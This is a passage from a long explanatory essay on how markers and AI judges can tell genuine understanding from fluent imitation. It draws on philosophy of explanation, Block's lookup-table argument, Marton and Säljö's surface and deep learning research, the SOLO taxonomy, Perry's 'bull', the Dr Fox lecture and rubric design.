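# Telling understanding from fluent imitation in student essays and AI explanations

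## What separates understanding from writing that only sounds like it?

Schools, universities and professional bodies use written answers to find out what people understand. A marker, a person who grades student work, reads an essay or exam script and infers what its author has grasped. Many markers score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. Since markers can't observe understanding directly, every criterion is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want to know. Essay length and the presence of the right technical terms can both be proxies for quality.

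Much of the trouble in grading comes from using fluency as a proxy for understanding. Fluent writing is well phrased, well organised and confident, whether or not the content is right. People who understand a subject often write fluently about it, so fluency is some evidence of understanding. But it fails as a proxy when people pick up a field's phrasing without learning the field.

Teachers now share this problem with AI developers and users. Developers often give the marker's job to a judge model, a language model that scores the output of a person or another model. Users receive AI explanations of work they could not have done themselves. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Such a supervisor reads an explanation much as a marker reads an essay, except that the marker usually knows the answer.

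Suppose that an examiner in a first statistics course asks why a larger sample narrows a confidence interval. A confidence interval is a range that a researcher puts around an estimate, such as the average height of adults in a city, using a method that captures the true figure a stated share of the time, usually 95%. One student writes:

> The confidence interval reflects the precision of the estimate. As sample size increases, the sample becomes more representative of the population, sampling variability and the standard error fall, and the estimate gains precision. The interval therefore narrows at any given confidence level.

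Another writes:

> The odd high ones and low ones cancel out more when you average loads of them. So if you did it all again you'd get nearly the same average, and the range doesn't need to be as wide.

The blunt answer gives the reason, though it uses none of the terms a rubric is likely to list. The polished answer uses them all but is circular. Gaining precision is the same thing as having a narrower interval. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, so its fall is what the examiner wanted explained.

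Still, the first student may understand the material and have written what students think examiners like. So the examiner also asks both authors what happens to the interval's width if the researcher quadruples the sample. It halves. When a researcher adds up *n* independent measurements, their chance errors partly cancel, so the typical error of the total grows only as √*n*. Dividing by *n* to get the average makes the typical error, and therefore the width, proportional to 1/√*n*. If heights have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 centimetres, the 95% interval is about 3.9 centimetres wide with 100 people and about 2 centimetres wide with 400.

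Nothing in the polished answer would help its author reach that result. The blunt answer gives its author somewhere to start, but someone who sees that errors cancel might still guess that the width falls to a quarter.

### Understanding as an ability

The follow-up question is useful if understanding is the ability to use an idea correctly across cases, including new ones, and to say what would change if the facts changed. Several philosophers hold a view of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Knowing a single fact can require much less. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, with no idea why or when it will stop.

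The philosopher Alison Hills calls this ability "cognitive control". In her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, someone accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because people in great need have a claim on our help, but has only a vague sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. This person can give a true explanation but, according to Hills, can't work with the relation between the two claims, for instance by drawing further inferences from it. Whoever wrote the polished answer could likewise be repeating a sentence from a lecture without being able to use it.

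Hills also thinks that understanding is hard or impossible to pass on just by telling someone, because abilities in general are. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, disagrees. He gives the example of someone who arrives late and says "traffic", and the listener understands at once why they are late. The example works because the listener already knows how traffic delays people, but a student new to statistics has no such background.

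James Woodward's theory of explanation says more exactly what the ability covers. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, takes the textbook derivation of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The result is

E = (1/2πε₀)(λ/r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The derivation shows why the field has the strength it has. It also lets a physicist work out what the field would be with twice the charge, or at a greater distance, or with the wire bent into a circle. And it makes clear what is irrelevant, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward holds that information which answers a range of these "what if things had been different" questions is both necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation.

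He adds the restriction that the questions must be about what would happen if a person or natural process intervened to change one factor and the effect came only through that factor. He does this because some patterns support predictions without explaining anything. For example, a falling barometer reading signals a coming storm, but moving the dial by hand neither causes nor prevents one.

The same test applies to the statistics question. Doubling the spread of the measurements doubles the width of the interval. Making the city ten times as large leaves the width almost unchanged, as long as the sample is a small part of the population. Population size has the same role here as the copper and the iron. In a harder case, a researcher "quadruples" the sample by copying each measurement three times. A student who has only memorised the square-root rule will say that the width halves. The calculated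 width does roughly halve, but the researcher has learned nothing new about the city, because the copies add no new errors to cancel the old ones.

Woodward's theory is about explanations, not the people who give them, and a student could recite his derivation by rote. A student who can't answer the what-if questions knows only its wording. Researchers who test language models use the term "keystone question" for one that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Education researchers make a related distinction between surface processing, which is reading to reproduce a text, and deep processing, which is reading to understand it.

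Some philosophers don't think that these abilities make understanding special. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge needs abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, one must be able to get the colour right when it changes. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". A marker need not settle whether understanding differs in kind from knowledge, since both sides accept that people who understand can do these things. Another disagreement matters more for exams. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to being able to state one's reasons, while Grimm allows that a person can understand something without being able to put it into words. If Grimm is right, written exams miss some people who understand.

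### The feeling of having understood

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) gives reasons to distrust people's own reports that they understand something. He argues that the sense of understanding, the satisfaction people feel when an explanation seems to fit, is a kind of confidence, and that confidence is a poor sign of truth. He suggests that the physician Galen must have felt this satisfaction when he attributed melancholy to black bile. Ptolemy was sure that the earth lay at the center of the universe.

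Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. For hindsight, he cites a study by the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards they asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. Explanations also come after the fact, so someone who has just heard one easily feels they knew it all along.

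As evidence of overconfidence, Trout cites an experiment in which people picked the more frequent of two causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they put the odds at 100 to 1, and between 85% and 90% of the time when they put them at between 10,000 and 1,000,000 to 1. Trout fears that people stop looking for a better explanation once they feel that they understand.

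This evidence is somewhat indirect, because picking a cause of death is not explaining anything, and Trout gives no separate test of why-questions. He says only that there is no reason to think them different. The psychologist Frank Keil's work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, is more direct. People often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Trout grants that the feeling of understanding accompanies some good explanations, including Darwin's, but argues that it cannot be used to tell good explanations from bad ones because it accompanies both.

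In grading, the feeling of understanding can mislead both the student and the marker. A student who writes a polished answer may sincerely believe that they have explained something. A marker who knows the subject may feel that the answer makes sense because they have supplied the missing reason themselves. Trout later addressed phrasing directly in a talk called "Why Fluent Explanations Feel Truth-y", described in the University of Pittsburgh's *What's a SOU worth* (2010).

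### The lookup table

If feelings are no guide, graders have to go by what people can do. Ned Block raised a well-known objection to relying on that alone. He argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That idea grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

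Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a team that writes down every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, and a simple machine stores it. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". A longer test would only require a longer list. The same method would pass an exam, since the list could include the right answers to the question about quadrupled samples and to every other follow-up an examiner had time to ask.

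Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, that makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has since calculated from the laws of physics that a machine working purely from memory could pass a test of a few seconds at most, as he reports in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). But Block's argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is.

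That seems right as a reply to those opponents, but a grader is not defining a concept and needs only evidence of ability over a range of cases. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) distinguish having excellent evidence for a claim from the claim being true. Block's machine shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, but they can still be excellent evidence of it.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, works out how strong such evidence can be. Suppose someone throws darts at random at a black board with a red region, and three quarters of them land on red. After four throws the red region could easily be small, but after a hundred it very probably covers more than half the board. In a test, the darts are random questions and the red region is the set of questions the candidate can answer. Shieber counts a candidate as having a general ability if they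 can answer more than half of all possible questions, and the examiner passes anyone who answers more than three quarters of *k* random questions correctly. The chance of passing someone without the ability is then below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

Examiners can seldom ask a hundred questions. If they ask five, chosen at random, a candidate who can answer half of all possible questions will get at least four right about 19% of the time. In practice, examiners return to favourite topics and students revise from past papers, so a table of memorised answers small enough to build can cover much of what comes up. Examiners can counter this by asking questions whose answers are unlikely to be in the table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table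 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12, but anyone who can multiply will find it.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Block's argument also depends on a fixed time limit and on judges who cannot compare notes. Judges who could might notice that one table produced all the conversations. Markers can compare notes, so they can recognize a stock paragraph when it turns up in thirty scripts. McDermott also argues that the table might count as intelligent after all if a programmer had derived it automatically from a working model of a mind.

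It is still partly unclear how language models produce good answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take Block's machine as their null hypothesis, and so assume that a model only memorises and repeats until there is evidence against this. They find that the models' abilities undermine many older criticisms of neural networks, but think rejecting the hypothesis also requires careful study of how the models learn and work internally.

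### Whose understanding?

A grader who gives credit for understanding makes two inferences. The first, based on the text, is that whoever produced the answer understood the idea. The second is that the person who submitted the answer is the one who produced it.

Block has an example in which only the second inference fails. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. Anyone who concludes from the moves that somebody understands chess is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Jones does. The same mistake can occur with contract cheating, where students hand in work that they paid or asked someone else to produce. The text may be sound evidence of understanding, but the understanding belongs to its real author. If the second statistics student got the blunt answer from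 a cousin, it is still a good answer, but it isn't evidence that the student understands.

Fluent imitation makes the first inference unreliable, because a student can write a polished answer entirely on their own without understanding any of it.

Rote learning falls between the two. A student who reproduces a textbook's explanation from memory writes every word in the exam hall, but the understanding on the page is the textbook author's, just as Block attributes his machine's intelligence to its programmers. Proving who wrote an exam script therefore doesn't establish whose understanding it shows. When a student submits a chatbot's essay, the second inference certainly fails, and whether the first holds depends on what the chatbot can do with the idea.

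The two inferences call for different evidence. More questions about the subject help test the first, while supervised conditions or a comparison with the student's earlier work help test the second. A follow-up question put to the student in person helps test both, but the examiner can't tell from a wrong reply about the quadrupled sample whether the student wrote the essay without understanding it or didn't write it at all. The difference hardly matters for a grade in statistics, but it matters a great deal if the examiner is considering a charge of misconduct.

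When an AI system explains its own answer, the second inference is about whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the answer.

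## What did research on surface and deep learning find?

Researchers in Göteborg, Sweden, gave surface and deep processing their names. In the first half of the 1970s, they gave students ordinary texts to read, then asked them what they had understood and how they had gone about reading. Everyone had the same text and instructions, so the differences in what they understood had to come from the students.

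### The Göteborg experiment

Dahlgren's *Learning Conceptions and Outcomes* summarises the text used in the best-known experiment, a newspaper article by Urban Dahllöf, a Swedish professor of education. An official study had found that far fewer students passed in the liberal arts and social sciences than in medicine or engineering. It recommended fixed combinations of subjects for everyone in the faculties with low pass rates. Dahllöf reanalysed the data, leaving out students over 25 because he assumed many of them wanted only a few terms of study, not a degree. He split the rest by university, sex, subject and school grades. Some groups passed about as often as medical students, while others did very badly. He concluded that the universities should help the groups with low pass rates and leave the others alone.

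Education students read the article individually, at their own pace, knowing that questions would follow. An interviewer then asked them to summarise it in one or two sentences and to say what its author intended. The researchers sorted the replies by meaning rather than wording into four levels. At level A, students said that the universities should take selective measures, for the weak groups only. At level B, they said only that measures should differ between groups. At level C, they said that the universities should take measures, which attributed to Dahllöf the kind of general reform he was arguing against. At level D, they said that there are differences between groups of students, and missed that he was arguing for anything.

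The interviewer also asked how they had read the article and whether anything in it had struck them as important. According to Marton and Säljö, in *Approaches to Learning*, some students had tried to memorise the text. One described thinking "I've got to remember this now" so hard that nothing stuck. Another felt a constant need to hurry, although there was no time limit. Other students had asked themselves what the point was, or had stopped to check whether a conclusion really followed. They hadn't tried to memorise anything, yet they remembered the article well. Marton and Säljö called the first way of reading surface processing and the second deep processing, and compared them with the levels of outcome for 30 students:

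| Level of outcome | Surface | Unclear | Deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Selective measures | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B. Differential measures | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C. Measures of some kind | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| D. Groups differ | 5 | 1 | 0 |

All nine deep readers reached level A or B, and 13 of the 14 surface readers reached C or D. Marton and Säljö conclude that the students who missed Dahllöf's argument had never looked for one.

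The match between how students read and what they understood is suspiciously neat, since Marton and Säljö admit that they searched the interviews for differences in reading that would correspond to the differences in understanding. A colleague, Lennart Svensson, analysed the same interviews by another method and agreed with them about how 25 of the 30 students had read. His agreement makes the categories look less arbitrary, but it doesn't add evidence from other students. Marton and Säljö also cite later studies in which researchers assessed reading and understanding independently and again found a close link. Marton and Säljö chose an easy article on a familiar topic, so it is unlikely that the surface readers just lacked background knowledge. Their case against the idea that the deep readers were brighter is weaker. They reply that the text was hardly demanding, and that a link with intelligence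 would not explain how the different readings came about.

### Asking for understanding

Marton tested whether students would learn more from a text if they had to answer the questions deep readers ask themselves about how its parts fit together. Thirty students read the first chapter of a political science textbook they were about to use. Half simply read it. The other half had to stop after each section, divide it into sub-sections, summarise each one in a sentence or two and say how they were related. The students who answered the questions scored lower on a test straight afterwards, averaging 34.5 against 45.7 for those who only read, and again more than two months later, averaging 21.0 against 30.2.

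The questions had made things worse. The same ones followed every section, so the students could predict them and skimmed each section for something to mention.

Säljö then tried a less direct method with 40 university students, who read several chapters of an education textbook and answered questions after each. One group got factual questions about names, percentages, terms and lists of causes. The other group had to show how the conclusions followed from the argument and judge whether the reasoning was sound. They also had to retell each chapter and briefly summarize its main points. After a final chapter, both groups answered both kinds of question.

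The group with factual questions took up surface reading, as Säljö had expected. In the other group, only about half the students understood the demands as he had meant them. The rest noticed that they would be asked for a summary after every chapter and read with that in mind. Marton and Säljö write that by the end these students "could summarise, but not demonstrate understanding", and call this the technification of learning.

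In the experiment with Dahllöf's article, students knew that questions were coming but not which ones, and their summaries of one or two sentences separated deep readers from surface readers very well. Once students could predict that they would be asked for a summary, many learned to produce one by naming the parts of the chapter, and summaries became much less useful for distinguishing deep from surface readers. These summaries were shallow, and a careful marker might still have noticed this in some of them, but a marker using a criterion such as "summarises the main points" would have had a reason to give them credit.

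Marton and Säljö explain both failures in the same way. Deep readers summarise as they go because they want to know what the author means. Summarising results from that attitude, so making students summarise doesn't produce it.

Exam conditions may push students further towards surface reading. In a study by Anders Fransson, only some students expected to give an oral report on a text in front of a video camera. How the students felt mattered more than which group they were in. All the students in the relaxed condition who were interested and free of anxiety read deeply, and all those who felt threatened, anxious and uninterested read for the surface.

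### Grading the structure of an answer

The four levels for Dahllöf's article apply only to that text. John Biggs and Kevin Collis, two Australian researchers, wanted levels that would work in any subject. In 1982 they published the SOLO taxonomy, short for Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome, which grades answers by how their ideas fit together. Auckland UniServices' *Cognitive Processes in asTTle* (2004), a report on a New Zealand school testing system that uses the taxonomy, summarizes the upper four levels as one idea, many ideas, related ideas and extended ideas. Below them is a prestructural level for answers that miss the question or only restate it. Biggs and Collis give the example of a student who explains why the seaward side of a mountain is wetter with "Because it rains more on the coastal side."

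Students asked why a larger sample narrows a confidence interval might give these five answers:

1. Prestructural: "Because a bigger sample gives you a more precise interval."
2. Unistructural: "Because you divide by the square root of *n*, and *n* has gone up."
3. Multistructural: "You divide by the square root of *n*. The standard error goes down. Also, one very tall person doesn't affect the average as much."
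4. Relational: "Everyone you pick is a bit above or below the true average. The more people you have, the more those differences cancel out, so the average would change less if you took another sample. The width of the interval depends on how much the average would change, so it gets narrower."
5. Extended abstract: "The differences only cancel like that if the people are picked independently. Then you need four times as many to halve the width. If you measure whole families, relatives tend to be tall or short together, so you learn less from each extra person. And if the tape measure is two centimetres out, that error is in every measurement and never cancels, so a huge sample gives you a narrow interval around the wrong height."

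The taxonomy separates the two answers from the statistics exam fairly well if the marker reads closely. The blunt answer is relational because it explains that errors cancel, which makes the average steadier and so narrows the range. The polished answer names one relevant fact, the falling standard error, but otherwise restates the question. A marker in a hurry could easily class it as relational too, because it has a "therefore" and an apparent chain of causes.

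Clear, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliably Classifying Novice Programmer Exam Responses using the SOLO Taxonomy*, tested how well markers agree. In an exam at the end of their first programming course, students read three short pieces of code and explained in plain English what each one did. An answer that goes through the code line by line is multistructural, and one that states its overall purpose is relational. The researchers left out the extended abstract level because the questions gave students little chance to reach it. Three raters independently classified the answers of 14 students, ignoring blanks.

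The three raters agreed most often on the easiest code, which adds up a list of numbers. They all agreed on 8 of 13 answers about it, compared with 1 of 14 for code that prints a square of asterisks and none of 10 for code that searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. They disagreed partly because they had added categories of their own and could give an answer more than one. The researchers then merged some categories, kept only each rater's first choice and calculated Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when raters' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. *W* was 0.96, 0.55 and 0.61 for the three pieces of code. Clear and colleagues call this moderate consistency, which seems fair for so small a sample.

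Their examples are more informative than the statistics. One student described the first piece of code line by line and ended by saying that it returns the sum of the numbers. All three raters classed the answer as relational, but they would have put it a level lower without that last sentence. Another student correctly wrote that the second piece prints a number of rows with the same number of stars in each, but gave the example of an input of 3 producing two rows of two, when it produces three rows of three. Two raters still called the answer relational, and the third called it relational with a minor error.

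The exam paper had also told students that they would earn more marks for stating the code's purpose than for describing it line by line. Clear and colleagues saw a risk that students would guess the purpose and that raters would be unsure which students had guessed.

Better agreement between markers can't solve the problem of memorised answers. The taxonomy grades the answer, and a student can learn a relational answer by heart from a lecture or a model script. Searching a sorted list by halving it is a standard example in programming courses, so some students may recognise the code and recite its purpose without being able to follow it. The extended abstract level is less vulnerable to memorisation only while its examples are new to the student. Once a teacher has discussed the faulty tape measure in class, students can repeat that example from memory too.

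Dahlgren also points out that the levels are so general that they can miss differences that depend on the subject. He describes a study in which 22 mechanical engineering students answered questions about bodies moving at constant speed, such as a car on a straight motorway. The forces on the car balance, but some students thought that the forward force had to be greater or the car wouldn't move. That answer is reasonably well structured, because it connects a reason to a conclusion, but the physics is wrong. Seven of the 22 gave this kind of answer before their mechanics course, and six did after it.

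Dahlgren's own study of an introductory economics course had a similar result. The students learned to use the terminology, but he found little sign that their thinking had changed about central ideas such as what sets a price. In his view, when students can answer exam questions from memory, their technical language can conceal misunderstandings.

### Do marks reward deep learning?

Svensson had already found that a student could do well without deep reading. Students who read their books as collections of separate details tended to find them dull and to work less, and their results suffered. Those who worked hard anyway did as well as the deep readers, at least in some subjects.

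Since then researchers have mostly measured deep and surface learning with questionnaires. Students rate statements about how and why they study and get separate scores for deep and surface approaches. Purdie and Hattie (1999), in *The relationship between study skills and learning outcomes*, combined 52 studies of study strategies and found low correlations with results. The correlation was positive for deep approaches and negative for surface approaches. Abraham, Richardson and Bond (2012), in *Psychological correlates of University students' academic performance*, combined 241 data sets on 50 possible correlates of university grades, including approaches to learning. The strongest correlate was students' confidence that they would do well.

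Schneider and Preckel (2017), in *Variables Associated With Achievement in Higher Education*, combined 38 meta-analyses, including that one. They report Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. For a deep approach *d* was 0.06, which they describe as no systematic relation with achievement. For a surface approach it was −0.39, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.19, so surface scores account for less than 4% of the variation in achievement. A strategic approach had the highest *d*, at 0.65. Strategic students want to do well and choose their methods to suit the task, like the students in Säljö's experiment who worked out that they would need a summary.

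A recent study of an anatomy course found much the same. Thompson, Vankayalapati and Taliwal (2025), in *The Impact of Learning Approach and Study Habits on Student Performance*, followed 73 students through two exams and allowed for their earlier grades. Deep scores had correlations of 0.10 and 0.20 with exam marks, neither statistically significant. Surface scores had a correlation of −0.25 with marks on one exam and 0.03 on the other. Even on the first exam's harder questions, which asked students to apply or analyse what they knew, the correlation with deep scores was only 0.05. With 73 students, a small effect could easily go undetected. The clearest finding was that students who increased their study hours relative to their classmates improved, whatever their approach.

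Perhaps exams don't reward understanding, or perhaps the questionnaires don't identify the students who understand. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, offer evidence for both. They used a task that shows what people have learned without asking them how they learn. Participants imagine that NASA has hired them to study an organism from Mars that absorbs one made-up element and releases another. In each of 200 or more trials, they see how much it absorbs, predict how much it will release and then see the correct amount. On a graph, the pairs of amounts form a V, or an upside-down V in one version. Afterwards, participants make predictions for absorbed amounts well outside the range they practised on.

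Some people find the rule and continue the lines of the V outside the practised range. Others memorise the pairs, and their predictions there stay close to the last value they saw. Both groups are equally accurate within the range, so distinguishing them requires questions beyond it, as with the multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12.

The same research group's earlier studies of chemistry and biology courses found that the two kinds of learner did equally well on exam problems that resembled class problems. The memorisers did worse on unfamiliar problems, and a difference in general ability did not explain the gap. So people who have learned quite different things get the same marks on an exam of familiar problems.

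In the new studies, McDaniel and colleagues compared results on the Mars task with two common questionnaires. Among 143 students who completed one of them, those who found the rule did not have higher deep scores or lower surface scores than those who memorised. The other questionnaire gave the same result among 113 students. Both samples were large enough that a medium-sized correlation would probably have shown up. The researchers suggest that people judge their own learning badly, and that a student may sincerely try to find the principle and still learn only a set of examples. Predicting the behaviour of a Martian organism is very different from reading a textbook, but the task did separate students who could handle unfamiliar exam problems from those who couldn't. That is closer to what an examiner wants to know than how students describe their own habits.

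### What the labels refer to

Some of the confusion in this field comes from how people cite the original paper. In *Approaches to Learning or Levels of Processing*, John Richardson (2015) points out that Marton and Säljö's 1976 article was about how students read particular texts in an experiment. Other authors often credit it with describing how students approach their everyday studies, which it did not discuss. Richardson traces the mistake to Marton and Säljö's own later writing, which used "approaches to learning" for both. He names a separate 1976 paper by Marton as the only correct source for approaches to everyday study.

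What a student did with one text on one occasion is a separate matter from how they usually study. Richardson (2017), in *Student Learning in Higher Education*, adds that the questionnaires measure a predisposition to study in a certain way, not what a student actually does in a particular task. If so, a marker could not use even an accurate questionnaire to determine whether the author of a given essay had understood it.

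The terms "surface" and "deep" have also come to describe different things. *Validity concerns with the Revised Study Process Questionnaire (R-SPQ-2F)* traces how Biggs tied the deep approach to an interest in personal growth, which concerns why people study. A report by Auckland UniServices applies the terms to test questions instead. Teachers classed each question by its SOLO level, with the two lower levels used counting as surface and the two upper ones as deep. One sample question at the highest level asks what Picasso was saying in his painting *Guernica*, which a student could answer with a sentence from a museum guide.

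Whether deep and surface learning look like opposites depends on the questionnaire. In the studies by McDaniel and colleagues, students with high deep scores tended to have low surface scores on one questionnaire, but the two scores were unrelated on the other. In a 2012 review, Daniel Dinsmore and Patricia Alexander had asked whether inconsistent definitions and measures could help explain why deep processing seems to improve results in some studies but not others.

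Memorising is not always a sign of surface learning either. Marton and colleagues interviewed students in Hong Kong because teachers had noticed that many Chinese students worked hard at memorising and still understood the material well. The high school students they interviewed tended to work out what something meant first and then memorise what they had understood. British students revising for their final exams did something similar. When a marker recognises a textbook sentence in an exam script, the student may therefore have memorised it without ever understanding it, or may have understood it first and memorised it later.

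## Why do well-phrased answers earn marks they do not deserve?

Markers often have to guess from a script how much the student understands, and some of their guesses are generous. In his 1963 essay *Examsmanship and the Liberal Arts*, William Perry describes a Harvard mathematics student who got an A− for discussing a book he had never opened, in a course he had never taken.

### Bull and cow

The student, whom Perry calls Metzger, was waiting for a play rehearsal when he met a friend who was going to a social science test. They were still chatting when they reached the tables. A proctor told everyone to sit down, and Metzger found a test paper in front of him. He signed it "George Smith" and began.

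The essay question asked students to discuss one favourable and one unfavourable comment on either of two books. Metzger chose Geoffrey Gorer's *The American People* because the title gave him some idea of the subject. He guessed from the name Geoffrey that the author came from an English-speaking culture, and he guessed that Gorer was an anthropologist because he knew that Margaret Mead, who wrote the other book, was one. He wrote about how hard it is for anthropologists to be objective about a culture close to their own, and concluded that the book portrayed Gorer as much as it portrayed the Americans. His friend, who knew the book in detail, got a C+.

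The marker wrote "Excellent work" in the margin and asked whether Metzger could have made his observations more specific. He had evidently noticed that the essay lacked detail, but he took this for a small flaw in a good essay rather than a sign that Metzger hadn't read the book.

Perry calls this kind of writing "bull", meaning a field's frameworks and points of view without any facts. He calls the opposite "cow", meaning facts without any sense of where they come from or why they matter. Perry noticed that Harvard's markers always recognised cow but usually gave it a C, partly out of pity for students who had worked hard. They failed bull when they caught it, but tended to reward it well when they didn't. He suggests that after an evening of scripts full of bare facts, markers are so relieved to meet a student who understands the field's problems that they are inclined to trust that student.

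Perry partly defends the A−. He argues that if a C is fair for students who list a book's details without relating them to the problems of anthropology, Metzger deserved more, because he at least knew what those problems were. Perry thinks a university should teach people how other fields organise knowledge. In his experience, students who understand this learn facts quickly, while those who only collect facts think they can fix a poor grade by adding a few generalities. He still reserves the straight A for work that combines facts with a framework.

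Perry is right that Metzger understood something. Metzger had picked up an idea about observers and cultures from conversations over meals, and he applied it to a new case. But he didn't understand Gorer's book. If Gorer had argued the opposite, Metzger could have handed in the same essay. The marker took a general grasp of anthropology as evidence of knowledge about one book. Perry bases his claim that such students learn facts quickly on his own years of advising them.

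New students already had a fair idea of what markers like. For five years, Harvard and Radcliffe asked all their freshmen to grade two answers to a history question. The official grades were C+ for the answer packed with dates and B+ for the one with hardly any. Perry reports that each year a larger majority judged the answers as most of the faculty would.

### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known experiment on impressive nonsense used a lecture rather than an exam. *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of the research (Strømsø, 2016), describes how Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor and introduced him to a group of university teachers as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on the mathematics of human behaviour. He lectured for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" and took questions for another half hour. The researchers had based the lecture on a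 popular article about game theory, which they filled with invented terms, false inferences and contradictions, and the actor added lively gestures and jokes.

The teachers rated the lecture highly, and so did two more groups who watched it on film. According to Armstrong (1980), none of the 55 people in the three audiences realised it was nonsense. Naftulin and his colleagues concluded in 1973 that the speaker had seduced his listeners into believing they had learned something.

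Their questionnaire doesn't support that conclusion very well. A commenter in *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the experiment, points out that it asked, for example, whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and whether he presented his material in an interesting way. People could honestly answer yes to both without having understood him, and the questionnaire never asked whether they had. Some of the written comments suggest that they hadn't, including one from a listener who thought that a few missing phrases would have tied the speaker's ideas together.

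Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), showed the original film to several groups of students and added the missing question of whether they had learned anything. The students again rated the lecture highly, but most reported that they had learned nothing new. About 30% did think they had learned something, as Strømsø notes, so Peer and Babad go slightly too far in considering the idea of seduction refuted. Participants who already knew some game theory recognised the content as meaningless and still found Dr Fox engaging.

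John Ware, one of the original researchers, and Reed Williams had meanwhile tested the effects of delivery and content separately. The same actor recorded six versions of a lecture on a medical topic. They covered many, some or few of the relevant points, and he delivered each with or without enthusiasm. Students rated the lecture and took a test on the full set of points. They rated the enthusiastic lectures equally highly however little they covered, but their test scores depended on what the lecture covered. Enthusiasm also raised the test scores, so it did help students learn.

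In 1982, Ware and Herbert Marsh published a reanalysis that weakened this result. The original studies had combined all the ratings into one total. When Marsh and Ware separated them, they found that the lecturer's enthusiasm mainly affected the ratings of enthusiasm, while the content affected the ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. When students knew in advance that they would earn money for correct test answers, only the content made a difference.

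Rating a lecture differs from grading a script, so this research offers little evidence of how often markers go wrong. It does show how much a rating depends on the form used to collect it. Most of Peer and Babad's students knew that they had learned nothing, but if the form had covered only organisation and interest, their answers would have made the lecture look like a success. In the same way, a marker can fill in a rubric honestly and still give a high total to an empty answer.

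### How a rubric adds up

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) contrasts two ways of grading. A holistic marker grades the work from an overall impression. An analytic marker scores the work on each criterion separately, then adds up the weighted scores. Universities moved steadily towards analytic grading from the mid-1990s, hoping to make grades less arbitrary and to show students the reasons for them.

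Suppose that the examiner in the statistics course uses the following rubric to mark the polished and blunt answers about why a larger sample narrows a confidence interval:

| Criterion | Marks available | Polished answer | Blunt answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses technical terms correctly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Connects sample size to the interval's width | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is clear and well organised | 2 | 2 | 1 |
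| Explains why larger samples vary less | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The polished answer scores higher even though the rubric offers marks for the reason the examiner wanted and the marker correctly awards it none of them. Because the marks are added together, marks for terminology can make up for those lost on explanation. The examiner could prevent this by requiring the explanation for a pass, but would have to decide in advance which criteria are essential.

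Sadler thinks no list of criteria can fully solve the problem. Published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection he assembled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Any usable rubric therefore leaves out most of the possible criteria. He proposes that a list is good enough only if nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but not good.

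University teachers told Sadler in conversation that they had met works of both kinds. Many dealt with the mismatch by adjusting the scores on individual criteria until the total matched the grade they thought right. Sadler doesn't estimate how often this happens. Adjusting the scores can raise the grade of a blunt answer that deserves better, but only if the marker's overall impression is sound. It would not have corrected Metzger's grade, because the essay as a whole impressed his marker.

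### Writing for the criteria

Sadler's argument would apply even if students never saw the rubric, but they usually do see it and write with it in mind. Torrance, Colley and colleagues (2005), in *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress*, studied post-16 assessment in England in school sixth forms, colleges, workplaces and adult education. They interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them.

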